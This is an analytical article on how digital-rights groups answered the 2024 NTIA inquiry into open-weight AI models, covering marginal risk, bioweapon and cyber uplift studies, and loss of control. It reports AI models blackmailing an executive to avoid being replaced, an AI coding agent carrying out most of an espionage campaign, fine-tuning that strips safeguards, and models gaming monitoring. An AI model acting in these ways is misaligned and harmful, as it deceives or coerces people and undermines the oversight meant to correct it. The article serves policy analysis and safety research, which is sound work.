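# Digital-rights groups and open-weight AI models in the 2024 NTIA inquiry

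## The 2024 inquiry and the groups that answered it

In February 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the US Commerce Department agency that advises the president on telecommunications and internet policy, asked the public what the government should do about powerful AI models that anyone can download. Meta, Mistral and several other developers were publishing such models, while OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, let people use its leading model only through a website or a paid API. NTIA wanted to know what benefits and dangers publication added, and whether the government should restrict it.

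Some of the replies came from groups better known for fights over surveillance, online speech and discrimination. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) works on civil liberties in the digital age. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) campaigns on privacy, and Public Knowledge works on open and competitive technology markets. The Open Technology Institute (OTI) is a program of the think tank New America. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) filed jointly with three other organizations. Most of these groups opposed broad restrictions on publishing models, but they differed over what the government should do instead. EPIC declined to favor either side.

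### What publishing the weights changes

An AI model uses a very long list of numbers, called weights, to turn an input, such as a typed question, into an output. During training, the model processes many examples, and software adjusts the weights until the outputs meet the developer's objective. Anyone who has the finished weights, the code to run them and enough computing power has a working copy of the model. Everyone else must use the developer's app or its API, an interface through which software sends inputs to a hosted model and gets outputs back.

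NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), the report that closed the inquiry, lists three consequences of publishing weights. The first is that outsiders can adapt the model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on new data. This takes far less money and skill than building a model from scratch. A university might fine-tune a model to teach it a language that its makers neglected, but someone else might do so to remove the safeguards that make it refuse dangerous requests, and then share the altered copy. People also get past the safeguards of closed models, with cleverly worded requests or by fine-tuning through an API, but NTIA judged that open-weight models have significantly fewer safeguards overall.

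Publication also cannot be undone, because people who have downloaded a file can go on sharing it after a hosting site such as Hugging Face deletes it. The French company Mistral, for example, released its model Mixtral 8x7B over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that no single party controls.

Finally, people can run the model on their own machines, where the developer cannot see what they do with it. A hospital or a bank can then use it without sending patient or customer records to the developer, but the same privacy hides misuse such as forgery. The two sides in the inquiry could therefore agree on most of these facts and still draw opposite conclusions from them.

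Developers have options between publishing everything and publishing nothing. NTIA described structured access, in which only vetted researchers get the weights, and staged release, in which a developer publishes components step by step so that problems can surface along the way.

### Why "open-weight" is not "open source"

Open-source software is software whose source code anyone may read, change and reuse. The term is often used in debates about AI, but it describes most open-weight models poorly, for two reasons.

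In *Comments of Public Knowledge*, Garcia, Bergmayer and Phillips (2024) distinguished weights from source code. They compared releasing weights alone to releasing freeware, a finished program that is free to download but comes without its source code. They said true openness would also include documentation of the model's architecture, the code for preparing data, training and running the model, and, perhaps most importantly, the training and testing data or at least a detailed account of them. Without the data, outsiders can study how a model behaves but have little evidence to explain why.

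The other reason is that a license can restrict how a model is used. CDT (2024) pointed out that many developers publish weights under licenses that forbid certain uses, an approach that grew out of safety worries, and gave Meta's Llama 2 license as an example. Open-source licenses, in the usual sense, don't limit use this way. A model that is free to download can therefore fall short of open source on both counts.

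For this reason most filers treated openness as a range. The civil-rights coalition of the ACLU, the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, the Center for American Progress and the National Fair Housing Alliance offered the most usable scheme. In the Leadership Conference's *Coalition Comments to NTIA on Open-Source AI Systems* (2024), the four groups asked NTIA to consider, for any release, which components the developer has made available (data, weights, source code, architecture) and in what way. A component is transparent if outsiders can access and vet it, reusable if they are able and licensed to use it again, and extensible if they can build on it, for instance by fine-tuning.

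Llama 2 illustrates the scheme. Its weights are extensible, since anyone who accepts the terms can fine-tune them, but they are reusable only within the license, and its training data is not available. Labeling the model simply "open" or "closed" would hide these differences. The coalition took its three attributes from the scholars David Gray Widder, Sarah West and Meredith Whittaker, who also warned of "openwashing", or calling systems "open" when they offer little more than an API. The coalition itself added that a large developer may profit from outsiders' work on its platform and later withdraw its commitment to openness, when smaller firms no longer have the means to compete alone.

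OTI tried to draw the range as a table. Trivedi and Meysenburg (2024), in *Comments of New America's Open Technology Institute*, set out four rows, from most open to most closed:

| What the developer shares | OTI's examples |
|---|---|
| Open code, published weights, information about training and about downstream effects | Mixtral, LLaMA |
| Open code, but no published weights and no information about sources and training | Grok |
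| Public access and some information, but closed code and no open weights | ChatGPT, Gemini |
| Proprietary access only, closed code, perhaps no information | Companies' internal systems, such as warehouse software |

The entry for Grok was wrong by the time OTI filed. Ten days earlier, on March 17, 2024, Elon Musk's AI company xAI had published the weights of Grok-1 under a permissive license. OTI was right that xAI had disclosed little about how it trained the model. Mixtral and LLaMA do belong among models with published weights, but OTI placed them too high, because neither Mistral nor Meta had given more than a general description of its training data. All three models belong in a row that the table lacks, for models with published weights and undisclosed training data. The omission is awkward because this kind of release was at the center of NTIA's inquiry.

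Trivedi and Meysenburg remarked in a footnote that the difficulty of placing even a few models on a simplified chart is a reason not to base regulation on such distinctions, and they asked for common rules across the whole range instead. Their own mistake with Grok lends this argument some support, but it supports a narrower conclusion than theirs. Whether a developer has published a model's weights is a yes-or-no question, so a rule based only on that would be easy enough to apply, whatever its other faults.

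### The president's order and NTIA's request

The inquiry began with Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on October 30, 2023. The order dealt with AI across the whole government, and one short section, 4.6, covered published weights. In that section, Biden acknowledged that publication could bring "substantial benefits to innovation, but also substantial security risks", and gave the removal of safeguards as an example of a risk. He gave the Secretary of Commerce 270 days to consult the public and report to him on benefits, risks and possible policy.

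Section 4.6 covered only what the order called dual-use foundation models. A foundation model is a large model, trained on broad data, that people can adapt to many tasks. It counted as dual-use if it had at least tens of billions of parameters, or weights, and performed well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten security, the national economy, or public health and safety. The order's examples were helping non-experts make biological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. Safeguards built in by the developer did not exempt a model.

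Public Knowledge objected to both parts of the term "dual-use foundation model." Garcia and colleagues doubted that "foundation model" would last as a regulatory category, because smaller models were already rivaling the largest ones. They also thought "dual-use" was the wrong word for most of the models it would cover. A system built to patch software flaws is strictly dual-use, because it can also find flaws to exploit. A general language model is risky only because it is good at so many things, and rules written for the first kind of system might burden it for its versatility.

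Read literally, the definition partly resolves this objection because it requires high performance at dangerous tasks, not just breadth. But NTIA read it loosely. Its report used "foundation model" and "dual-use foundation model" as synonyms and gave Mixtral 8x7B as an example, without showing in that passage that Mixtral could do any of the dangerous tasks on Biden's list. Public Knowledge had reason to fear that the label would be applied to any large model.

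NTIA posted its call for comments, *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), online on February 21 and published it in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal of official notices, on February 26. Comments were due 30 days later, on March 27. Among other questions, NTIA asked how many recipients make a model "widely available," whether anyone can regain control of weights once they are released, and what hosting sites should be willing to carry. It also invited discussion of models outside the order's definition.

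The request already described "gradients" of openness. On March 22, five days before the deadline, NTIA's administrator, Alan Davidson, said in a speech that his staff had learned the importance of marginal risk, meaning the risk a release adds beyond what closed models, the internet and other existing tools already allow. This was the test the digital-rights groups most wanted NTIA to adopt, so they were making their case to an official who had publicly accepted their framework, though not necessarily their conclusions.

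NTIA (2024) gave the number of written comments as 332 in a notice of April 5 and again in its report. The Open Source Initiative (OSI), the nonprofit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, gave 362 in *Compelling responses to NTIA's AI Open Model Weights RFC*. NTIA's own figure is preferable.

Section 4.6 of Biden's order directed the Secretary to submit a report with recommendations, so NTIA's conclusions were only advisory. The report, released in July 2024, favored monitoring over immediate restriction. Other parts of the order did impose duties, such as requiring companies developing the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. Another agency or Congress would have had to act to limit the publication of weights.

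### The fear of export controls and the joint letter

The groups were thinking of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), another part of the Commerce Department, which decides which American goods and technologies need an export license. NTIA could recommend that BIS write a rule requiring a license to export weights. Because anyone in the world can download a file from a public website, such a rule would in practice require a license to publish weights.

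There were signs that officials were considering it. In December 2023 Alan Estevez, the Under Secretary who ran BIS, said at Georgetown University that his staff were discussing large language models and that a team was "working on what's the answer". Two months earlier the journalist Karen Hao had reported in *The Atlantic* that the department was weighing a blockade on general-purpose AI programs. This is weak evidence of a plan, but it explains why the groups wrote to the Secretary, who oversaw both agencies, instead of relying on the NTIA docket alone.

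CDT and Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, drafted the March 25, 2024, letter to Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, *Openness and Transparency in AI Provide Significant Benefits for Society*. In it, 23 organizations and 24 academics agreed on three points.

1. Open models can bring significant benefits, and policy should sustain them. The signers named competition and research, the protection of civil rights through outside audits, and safety.
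2. Policy should rest on clear evidence of marginal risk.
3. Where such evidence exists, the government should choose among many possible remedies and fit them to the harm. The signers preferred enforcing existing law, on civil rights and unfair trade for example, to broad limits on who may have the weights.

Under the last point, the signers argued against export controls. They wrote that controls on encryption in early web browsers had held back international e-commerce. Controls on model weights could likewise slow American innovation, hamper safety testing that depends on access to open models, and weigh most heavily on small firms that could not easily afford licensing. They added that such controls might be impractical and that courts might find them unconstitutional. The signers asked for a public comment period on any BIS proposal and for a review including the agencies responsible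 for competition, civil rights and science, "not just the agencies that oversee national security". They copied in Estevez and the heads of the Federal Trade Commission and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau.

The first point is weaker than it looks because its evidence concerns software that comes with its source code. To show the value of openness, the signers cited estimates that open-source software is worth more than $8 trillion and forms part of 96% of commercial software. Public Knowledge, a signer, told NTIA the same week that weights alone are closer to freeware. CDT made the analogy more carefully in its own filing, conceding that the history of open source doesn't guarantee that open models will have all the same good effects. The signers also conceded in the letter, "We do not claim that openness is always beneficial."

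The three points were fairly general, so a mixed group could agree to sign. Besides CDT, OTI and Public Knowledge, the signers included the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Fight for the Future, which campaign on digital rights; Creative Commons and Library Futures; and two think tanks that are usually wary of regulation, the R Street Institute and the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF). The Allen Institute for AI and EleutherAI, which also signed, had a direct interest because they publish models themselves. Other signers were the Federation of American Scientists, which atomic scientists founded in 1945, and the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings AI companies together with academics and advocates. The academics who signed included the security expert Bruce Schneier of Harvard and the computer scientists Percy Liang of Stanford and Dawn Song of Berkeley.

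EPIC and the ACLU did not sign. The ACLU's absence does not imply dissent, because its coalition made much the same case for openness as an aid to auditing, and one coalition member, the National Fair Housing Alliance, signed both documents. EPIC, however, recommended neither open nor closed models in the summary of its comment (EPIC, 2024). It argued that openness makes AI systems easier for outsiders to assess but makes it harder to hold anyone liable for the harm they do. It said NTIA had to decide which was the greater obstacle to regulation, the difficulty of assessing closed models or the difficulty of assigning liability for open ones.

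The signers disagreed in their separate filings. ITIF's *Public Interest Group Offers New Liability Regime for Closed AI Foundation Models* (2024) reports that Public Knowledge wanted developers of closed models to carry heavier responsibilities than developers of open ones, while R Street wanted NTIA to be "agnostic" between the two. The table below also includes the Future Society, an AI governance nonprofit that did not sign the letter and asked for more government control than most signers did.

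| Filer | What it asked for | Source |
|---|---|---|
| CDT | Government investment in sound tests and best practices; a way to notice if future models cross a danger line; any rule to respect the First Amendment | CDT |
| Public Knowledge | Heavier duties for closed developers; a liability safe harbor for open models that undergo testing and certification; sector regulators plus an expert AI agency | Garcia and colleagues |
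| OTI | Study of marginal risk; common requirements for all foundation models; attention to wider foreign-policy aims; software liability rules that leave room for open models | Trivedi and Meysenburg |
| Civil-rights coalition | Openness defined by component and attribute; independent audits; no blanket exemption for "open" systems | Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights |
| EPIC | A judgment on which is the greater hurdle, outside assessment or liability, before favoring open or closed models | EPIC |
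| Partnership on AI | Safeguards for all foundation models, in proportion to risk; voluntary frameworks as part of the answer | OSI |
| R Street | Flexible processes involving many parties; no arbitrary limits on the power of open-source systems | OSI |
| The Future Society | Government risk categories, thresholds and required safeguards tied to test results | OSI |

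## The test of marginal risk

CDT told NTIA that the case for a substantial added risk from existing or imminent open-weight models had "not yet been adequately made". It took its standard of proof from *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), by Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues. The paper, dated one day after NTIA's request appeared in the Federal Register, turned the idea of marginal risk into a procedure for assessing deliberate misuse. "Marginal" means additional, as in economics, so a marginal risk can be large.

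Two of the 25 authors, Kevin Bankston and Miranda Bogen, worked at CDT, and others came from Meta, GitHub, Hugging Face and EleutherAI, which publish or host open models. CDT was therefore relying on a framework its own staff had helped write. The framework has since gained wider acceptance. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review by a large panel of outside experts, described a "high-level consensus" that policymakers should judge greater openness by its marginal risk. Most of the later disagreement is about how to apply the test.

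### Six steps

Kapoor and colleagues adapted their framework from threat modeling, the computer security practice of identifying who might attack a system, how, and what defenses already exist. They then used the framework to score seven earlier studies of AI misuse. One was *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access to pandemic agents?* (2023), in which Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues warned that published weights could help untrained people obtain dangerous viruses.

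| Step | What the analyst must establish | How Gopal and colleagues scored |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Threat | Who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources | Clear: people without training obtain pandemic pathogens |
| 2. Existing risk | How much of this harm occurs, or could occur, without open models | Missing |
| 3. Existing defenses | The laws, technology and practical obstacles that already limit it | Partial: covers scarce expertise and existing immunity, but not controls on raw materials or DNA synthesizers |
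| 4. Evidence of added risk | What open models add to that starting point | Missing: no comparison with the internet, and no evidence on how well closed models' safeguards hold |
| 5. New defenses | How easily society could counter the added risk | Missing: proposes liability and insurance without evidence that they would work |
| 6. Assumptions | What the analysis takes for granted, and how it could be wrong | Missing |

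Six of the seven studies fell short on at least one step. Kapoor and colleagues cautioned that an incomplete study is not necessarily wrong, but on its own it does not show that open models add risk. Nor does it show that they add none. Overall, they concluded that research was insufficient to characterize marginal risk for several kinds of misuse.

The test can also show that open models add risk. Kapoor and colleagues applied all six steps to sexual images of real people made without their consent. Image editing software had made such pictures possible for years, but someone can fine-tune an open image model on a particular person and share it with people who have no technical skill. Many of these models run on a phone or a laptop. The researchers concluded that open models already posed considerable marginal risk here, and that plausible defenses seemed hard to find. CDT acknowledged that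 these harms were real and serious but mostly set them aside, because NTIA's inquiry was about threats to security.

Kapoor and colleagues also said that their framework offers no way to weigh the added risk of a release against its benefits, or to count what society loses when a developer withholds a model. They said it covers only dangers that someone has already identified, and in a footnote they excluded scenarios in which an AI system takes control from people.

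### Biological weapons: the starting point

The first three steps describe the world before open models. On the threat, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) considered four attackers in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, a study for the think tank RAND. They were a doomsday cult, a domestic terrorist group, a faction trying to destabilize a region to help its political allies, and a private military company preparing the ground for a conventional war. These attackers differ in money, skill and aims, so a model might help one but not another.

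The existing risk comes from attacks that are rare but could do enormous damage. Mouton and colleagues counted 36 biological attacks among the 209,706 attacks recorded in the Global Terrorism Database over 50 years, or about 0.02 percent, with a median death toll of zero. But they noted that a university laboratory might resurrect a virus similar to smallpox for as little as $100,000, while a vaccine against such a virus can cost more than $1 billion to develop.

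The main existing defense is the difficulty of the work, which requires a pathogen, equipment, supplies, and practical skill that people usually learn in a lab. Information is a weaker barrier. CDT quoted a 1997 Justice Department report, which found that anyone interested in making a weapon of mass destruction could easily find detailed instructions in reference books, underground publications, and on the internet. CDT argued that this was still true.

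### The RAND and OpenAI experiments

Most of CDT's evidence for the fourth step came from two experiments published in January 2024. Mouton and colleagues gave 12 teams of three researchers seven weeks, and up to 80 hours per person, to write an operational plan for a biological attack. For each of the four scenarios, one team had only the internet, and two others had the internet and one of two unnamed language models in their summer 2023 versions.

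Four biology experts and four security experts scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). The main measure, viability, was the geometric mean of a plan's biological and operational scores (the square root of their product), which penalizes uneven plans. One team scored 4.50 for operations but 1.25 for biology, so its viability was 2.37, compared with an ordinary average of 2.88.

Teams with only the internet averaged 3.52. Teams with a language model averaged 3.30, or 0.22 points lower. The p-value was 0.64, meaning that if the models made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 64 percent of the time. Teams with LLM A scored 0.12 points higher than the internet-only teams, and teams with LLM B scored 0.56 points lower. Neither difference was statistically significant, and no team produced a plan that the experts considered satisfactory.

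RAND added three teams to see whether prior knowledge mattered. Two had operational experience but little background in biology or language models, and their plans ranked lowest and third-lowest of all 15. The third team was skilled at getting past models' safeguards, and its plan scored highest, at 5.24. Its chat logs showed that this was mostly due to careful reading of published research, not to the model. The score is also somewhat inflated, because only four experts judged the plan and they skipped the group discussion, which had lowered the other scores by more than half a point on average.

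OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a larger experiment with shorter tasks. The company recruited 50 biologists with PhDs and laboratory experience and 50 people who had taken at least one university biology course. It randomly gave half of each group access to the internet and GPT-4, its leading model at the time. The other half could use the internet but no generative AI. Each person answered questions on five stages of creating a biological threat, from choosing an agent to releasing it. Specialists who did not know which answers had involved AI graded them out of 10.

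GPT-4 raised accuracy by an average of 0.88 points among the experts and 0.25 among the students, and completeness by 0.82 and 0.41 points. The researchers found no gain in originality or speed, and the participants did not find the tasks noticeably easier. None of the differences met the stricter significance threshold that the researchers used because they had run many comparisons.

CDT wrote that the two studies had each concluded that the information from language models was "essentially similar" to what people could find online. That is a fair account of RAND's conclusion but not of OpenAI's. OpenAI interpreted its results to mean that access to its research version of GPT-4 "may increase experts' ability to access information about biological threats".

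### What a null result can show

A result that misses statistical significance may mean there is no effect or that the experiment was too small to detect one. RAND's published figures imply a standard error of about 0.45 points. On an ordinary t-test, the results are consistent with anything from a loss of about 1.2 points to a gain of about 0.8. A gain of 0.8 would be considerable, since the internet teams averaged 3.5. Mouton and colleagues warned that differences between teams probably mattered more than access to a model, and recommended using more teams in future.

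OpenAI's researchers wrote that with 100 participants they could detect only very large effects. They added in a footnote that the improvement would have been statistically significant if they had tested only total accuracy. They also questioned the usual threshold for significance, which is strict so that scientists don't report effects that aren't real. For someone who wants early warning of a dangerous model, missing a real effect is worse.

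The two studies also differ in how freely the models answered. LLM A refused many detailed questions, and the teams using it went back to Google. The OpenAI students used the public GPT-4 and spent some of their time trying to get around its safeguards. Only the OpenAI experts had a version that answered dangerous questions directly. That version most resembles an open-weight model with its safeguards removed, and the group that used it made the largest gain. The comparison with the students is imperfect because the experts knew more biology and may have asked better questions. Even so, CDT's evidence was weakest in the condition closest to what NTIA was asking about.

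CDT was justified in saying that nobody had clearly demonstrated an added risk. It attributed the lack of evidence to attackers already being able to find what they needed, but the experiments were too small to establish that explanation. CDT also acknowledged that no comparable public research existed on chemical or nuclear weapons, yet called it reasonable to assume that the results would be similar. It had criticized advocates of restriction for also making untested assumptions.

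### Controls at the physical choke points

Kapoor and colleagues' fifth step is to assess what new defenses could do. CDT argued that even a model that provides useful information might not make an attack more likely, because the main obstacles are material and logistical. It cited Michael Montague, a research analyst at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on catastrophic risks from AI. Montague had concluded that attackers with few resources could not produce a biological threat agent.

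If so, governments should concentrate on the places where a plan has to become a physical object. DNA synthesis is the clearest example, because companies that make DNA to order can check both the sequence and the customer before shipping. Biden's order already sought to strengthen such screening. CDT also pointed to six proposals on AI and biosecurity from a meeting of senior experts at the Rockefeller Foundation's center in Bellagio. Only one concerned safeguards on language models. The others included mandatory synthesis screening, earlier detection of outbreaks and new norms for laboratory safety. Several of these measures would also help against natural epidemics.

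CDT also doubted controls on large models because small, specialized ones may be more dangerous. Its example was Evo, a model that generates DNA sequences and has only 7 billion parameters. A rule limited to dual-use foundation models would have missed Evo, because the executive order's definition requires "tens of billions" of parameters.

MITRE (2024), a nonprofit that runs research centers for the US government, partly supports CDT's position. It found that a lack of reagents, equipment and tacit knowledge (skill people learn by practice and rarely write down) would hinder most people who tried to use AI in biotechnology. But it also listed access to models among the serious choke points for using advanced AI tools, and publishing a model's weights removes that choke point.

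A government could adopt controls on both materials and weights. CDT's argument supports synthesis screening, but it does not show that limits on publication would achieve nothing. The two kinds of control are also related. OpenAI's graders counted a new way around synthesis screening as an example of an original answer, though originality scores were low with and without GPT-4. If a later model did better, it would weaken the barrier on which CDT relied. RAND's report also mentions Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult whose attack with botulinum toxin failed because its members lacked knowledge of the bacterium, not just supplies.

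The sixth step concerns assumptions. CDT assumed that a language model could give people facts but not practical competence. In 2024 no one could tell whether this was right, because both experiments graded written answers and involved no laboratory work.

### The biological evidence since 2024

By mid-2025 Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, expected some successors to its o3 model to reach the company's high-risk classification for biology (Fortune, 2025). This was a developer's forecast about its own products, but experiments published in 2026 support part of it.

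*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports an experiment on biology tasks done at a computer, such as answering technical questions and writing code. Novices with language models answered over 17 percent correctly, compared with about 5 percent for novices with only the internet. On a test of practical virology knowledge, novices with language models scored 0.277 on average and those with only the internet scored 0.051. The difference was statistically robust, and novices with language models often approached or exceeded the accuracy of human experts.

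*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a laboratory trial in which researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to work with language models or with the internet alone. The main outcome, registered in advance, was completing three core steps in constructing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed them (5.2 percent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent).

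The null result is also imprecise. The ratio of the success rate with AI to the rate without it was 0.79, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut the success rate by three quarters or more than doubled it. People with AI did somewhat better at growing living cells (cell culture). Among those who stayed for the whole study, 80 percent succeeded with AI and 63 percent without, a statistically significant difference. Across all participants, the advantage was just short of statistical significance. The comparison of all participants is more reliable, because people who drop out of one group may differ from those who drop out of the other.

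CDT's claim that nobody had shown an added biological risk therefore now holds only in part. It no longer holds for knowledge, since language models now give novices much more than they can find online. It still holds for novices using mid-2025 models to carry out the laboratory work from start to finish. The trial is the best evidence so far for CDT's view that physical work is the harder barrier, but it does not cover trained biologists, who might get more out of the same model, or the more capable models released since.

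### Added to what?

The RAND and OpenAI studies compared people who had a language model with people who had the internet, and neither compared open models with closed ones. CDT could still use them, because if no language model adds anything to what the internet provides, an open-weight one doesn't either. But the results on computer-based tasks now show that language models do add something, at least for knowledge. The next question is how much someone gains from an open-weight model that they could not get from a closed one supervised by its developer.

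CDT answered that closed models are a poor barrier. Researchers had shown that fine-tuning weakens safeguards in open and closed models alike, so CDT doubted that the fragility of safeguards was a key difference between them. Yet its own examples illustrate a remaining difference: a company running a closed model can act when people misuse it. Microsoft adjusted its filters after people used its image tool to make fake sexual pictures of Taylor Swift, and the voice company ElevenLabs blocked a user who had imitated President Biden in automated phone calls.

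CDT conceded that the publisher of an open-weight model cannot recall it or consistently monitor its users. It called this structural difference "clearly relevant" to safety, but added that closed developers also enforce their rules imperfectly. That is true, but imperfect enforcement still stops some misuse, so publication adds more risk relative to a monitored closed model than a comparison of safeguards alone would suggest. Kapoor and colleagues warned against assuming that closed release is intrinsically safer and advised examining how well its defenses work, but they did not say that those defenses have no effect.

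The inability to monitor users also affects the evidence of misuse. The developer of a closed model can search its logs for criminal use and publish what it finds. The developer of an open-weight model usually has no logs, so evidence of criminal use has to come from police investigations, seized computers or chance discoveries. A test that requires evidence of actual misuse will therefore tend to understate the misuse of open models.

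A different problem arises when the baseline includes open models already in circulation, which are part of it only because someone published them. CDT asked NTIA to compare new models with "smaller models that carry similar risks" and would be much harder to contain. It reasoned, for example, that large open models might add little to the problem of abusive images of children, because specialized open models could already make them.

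Small increases in risk accumulate across releases. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a regulator objects to any release that raises the chance of some attack by 10 percent or more. Ten successive releases that each raised it by 9 percent would all pass, and together they would make the attack about 2.4 times as likely. Under this test, a close copy of an existing model would seem to add no risk, however dangerous both models were.

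The rising baseline is nonetheless right for some decisions. If an equivalent model is already available everywhere, withholding another one protects nobody, so a developer deciding on a single release can reasonably treat existing models as given. A government deciding whether to allow such releases in general needs to compare the whole series of releases with a world in which they did not happen. NTIA faced this broader question. Kapoor and colleagues' framework permits such a comparison, since it allows for hypothetical baselines, but CDT did not make one.

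### Cyberattack

CDT found the danger of AI-assisted hacking "under-evidenced". It relied on a February 2024 study in which Microsoft and OpenAI examined how hostile groups used language models that the companies monitored. The companies saw attackers using AI as another productivity tool, but no especially novel techniques. CDT added that defenders would have the same capabilities as attackers and could use them to find and repair flaws first, though it did not claim to know who would gain more.

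Kapoor and colleagues gave a more detailed reason for thinking the marginal risk was low, using the example of automated searches for software vulnerabilities. Attackers have an advantage because they need only one exploitable flaw, while defenders must deal with all of them. But attackers had used automated search tools for years, and the researchers knew of no case in which a malicious user had succeeded with an open model. A closed model might not help much to identify malicious users, because a request to find flaws in a piece of code looks the same whether it comes from an attacker or the code's owner. The researchers also showed the same faulty code to ChatGPT and the open-weight Llama 2, and both found the problem.

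They said this conclusion depended on defenders keeping better access to the best tools and investing in using them, and on better models not dramatically changing the balance between attack and defense. They limited the conclusion to finding vulnerabilities and said malware creation needed separate analysis.

CDT did not mention that the Microsoft and OpenAI study covered only closed models, which the two companies could monitor, so it could not show how people were using open ones. The study's finding about novelty is also out of date. In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, described a group that it judged to be sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Anthropic's coding agent against roughly 30 organizations and broke into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90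 percent of the work, with people stepping in at a few decision points.

Both sides can draw on this case. The attackers got through a closed model's safeguards, which supports CDT's view that closed models can be misused too. But Anthropic noticed the campaign, investigated it and banned the accounts. If the same group had run an open-weight model of similar ability on its own computers, the developer could have done none of this. CDT's claim that AI had brought no new kind of attack no longer holds, but it is still right that defenders get the same tools. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) lists defensive work among the benefits of open weights, since defenders can adapt a model and run it on their own infrastructure. This doesn't settle whether attackers or defenders benefit more, because a hospital with an old computer system may take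 months to repair a flaw that an attacker can exploit the same day.

### AI that escapes human control

CDT was most skeptical of what it called emergent risks, in which an AI system deceives people, copies itself to other computers or acts against human aims. It agreed that no one should dismiss these dangers out of hand, because the harm could be vast even if the probability were low, but it thought the evidence for them was poor. It wrote that the main arguments came from philosophers and predated today's language models, and that papers on the subject usually offered theory and illustrative scenarios. It also considered scholars' estimates of the probability of catastrophe to be expressions of belief more than measurements.

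Advocates of restriction had argued that models gain abilities suddenly and unpredictably as they grow. CDT cited research showing that these apparent jumps depend on how one measures performance, and that improvement is steady, though very fast, on other measures. It added that high scores might also reflect test questions that had been in the training data, and that it was unclear how a rogue system would gain control of the physical assets it would need to do great harm.

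These objections vary in strength. An argument's origin does not determine whether it is right, and an idea that predates language models may still describe them. Steady but very fast improvement also leaves little time to respond. The point about physical assets is stronger, but it has a weakness similar to that of the argument about laboratories, since a system that can persuade or pay people may not need to do physical work itself.

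CDT was correct in 2024 that there was little direct evidence of deception, but more appeared the following year. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch, Wright and colleagues tested 16 models from several developers as email assistants in a fictional company. In one scenario, the model learned that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 96 percent of runs, and DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model, did so in 79 percent. The researchers had designed the scenario to leave the model few other options, and they knew of no such case in real use. Their results show that current models can choose harmful deception under pressure, but not how often this happens.

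The open and closed models in this experiment behaved similarly, so their deception alone is little evidence about the risk of publishing weights. On this point, CDT's position has held up better than some of its reasons for it. Tse and colleagues, writing in November 2026, left loss of control out of their list of risks that open release makes worse because they found no substantial evidence that it does. They promised to add it if such evidence appeared. Open release could still plausibly worsen this risk, for a reason that follows from CDT's own concession about recall. A developer can withdraw a closed model that turns out to behave dangerously, but an open-weight model with the same defect stays available, and fixes reach only the users who choose to install them. Tse and colleagues describe this spread of flaws as an accident risk and give a model's ability to game monitoring as an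 example of such a flaw.

### Testing before a release that no one can undo

CDT could not rule out that future open-weight models would pose material added risks, so it wanted the government to be able to notice when "some future model crosses that risk threshold". The government would learn this from market surveillance, which would track what models can do, and perhaps from disclosure by developers.

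This plan is hard to reconcile with the permanence of publication. If the government discovers the threshold by observing a published model, it will be too late. The safety organizations gave this as a central reason to act before the evidence was complete. OpenAI has since taken a similar position on its own safeguards, writing in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* that it would not wait for a biological event to decide what was sufficient. CDT's test answers the objection only if someone applies it before release to the finished model, modified as an attacker could modify it.

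OpenAI tested marginal risk in August 2025 before it released its open-weight gpt-oss models. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe how they fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, on the assumption that someone else would do so later, and compared it with other systems. The fine-tuned model performed worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company rated below its high-risk level. Relative to existing open-weight models, it might have raised biological capability slightly, but it did not advance the frontier substantially. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the models.

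This was a much better test than the 2024 experiments for deciding on a release, because it examined what publication would make available. However, it measured what the model could do, not how much it would help a person. The comparison with o3 tied the decision to an absolute level of danger, but the test also relied on a comparison with other open models, which would have become easier to pass with every competitor's release.

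Tse and colleagues proposed a stricter rule for such tests in a joint framework from Concordia AI, a safety organization, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes model weights. They argued that the same dangerous ability is more likely to cause harm in an open-weight model than in a closed one, because the developer cannot limit access or watch for abuse after release. They therefore recommended a lower threshold for concern for open-weight models. They also noted that the largest open-weight models need so much computing power and expertise that well-resourced attackers are the main worry, which tends to reduce the risk. Two and a half years after CDT asked for a way to recognize the danger threshold, they reported that no one had yet set risk thresholds specific to open-weight models.

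## Open weights as a means of research and audit

The digital-rights groups wanted NTIA to balance the dangers of publishing model weights against what outsiders could learn from them. CDT argued that independent researchers can study a closed model only from the outside, while anyone can examine the inner workings of an open-weight one. It relied on *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), which sorts methods of testing AI systems by the access each one needs.

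### What each kind of access allows

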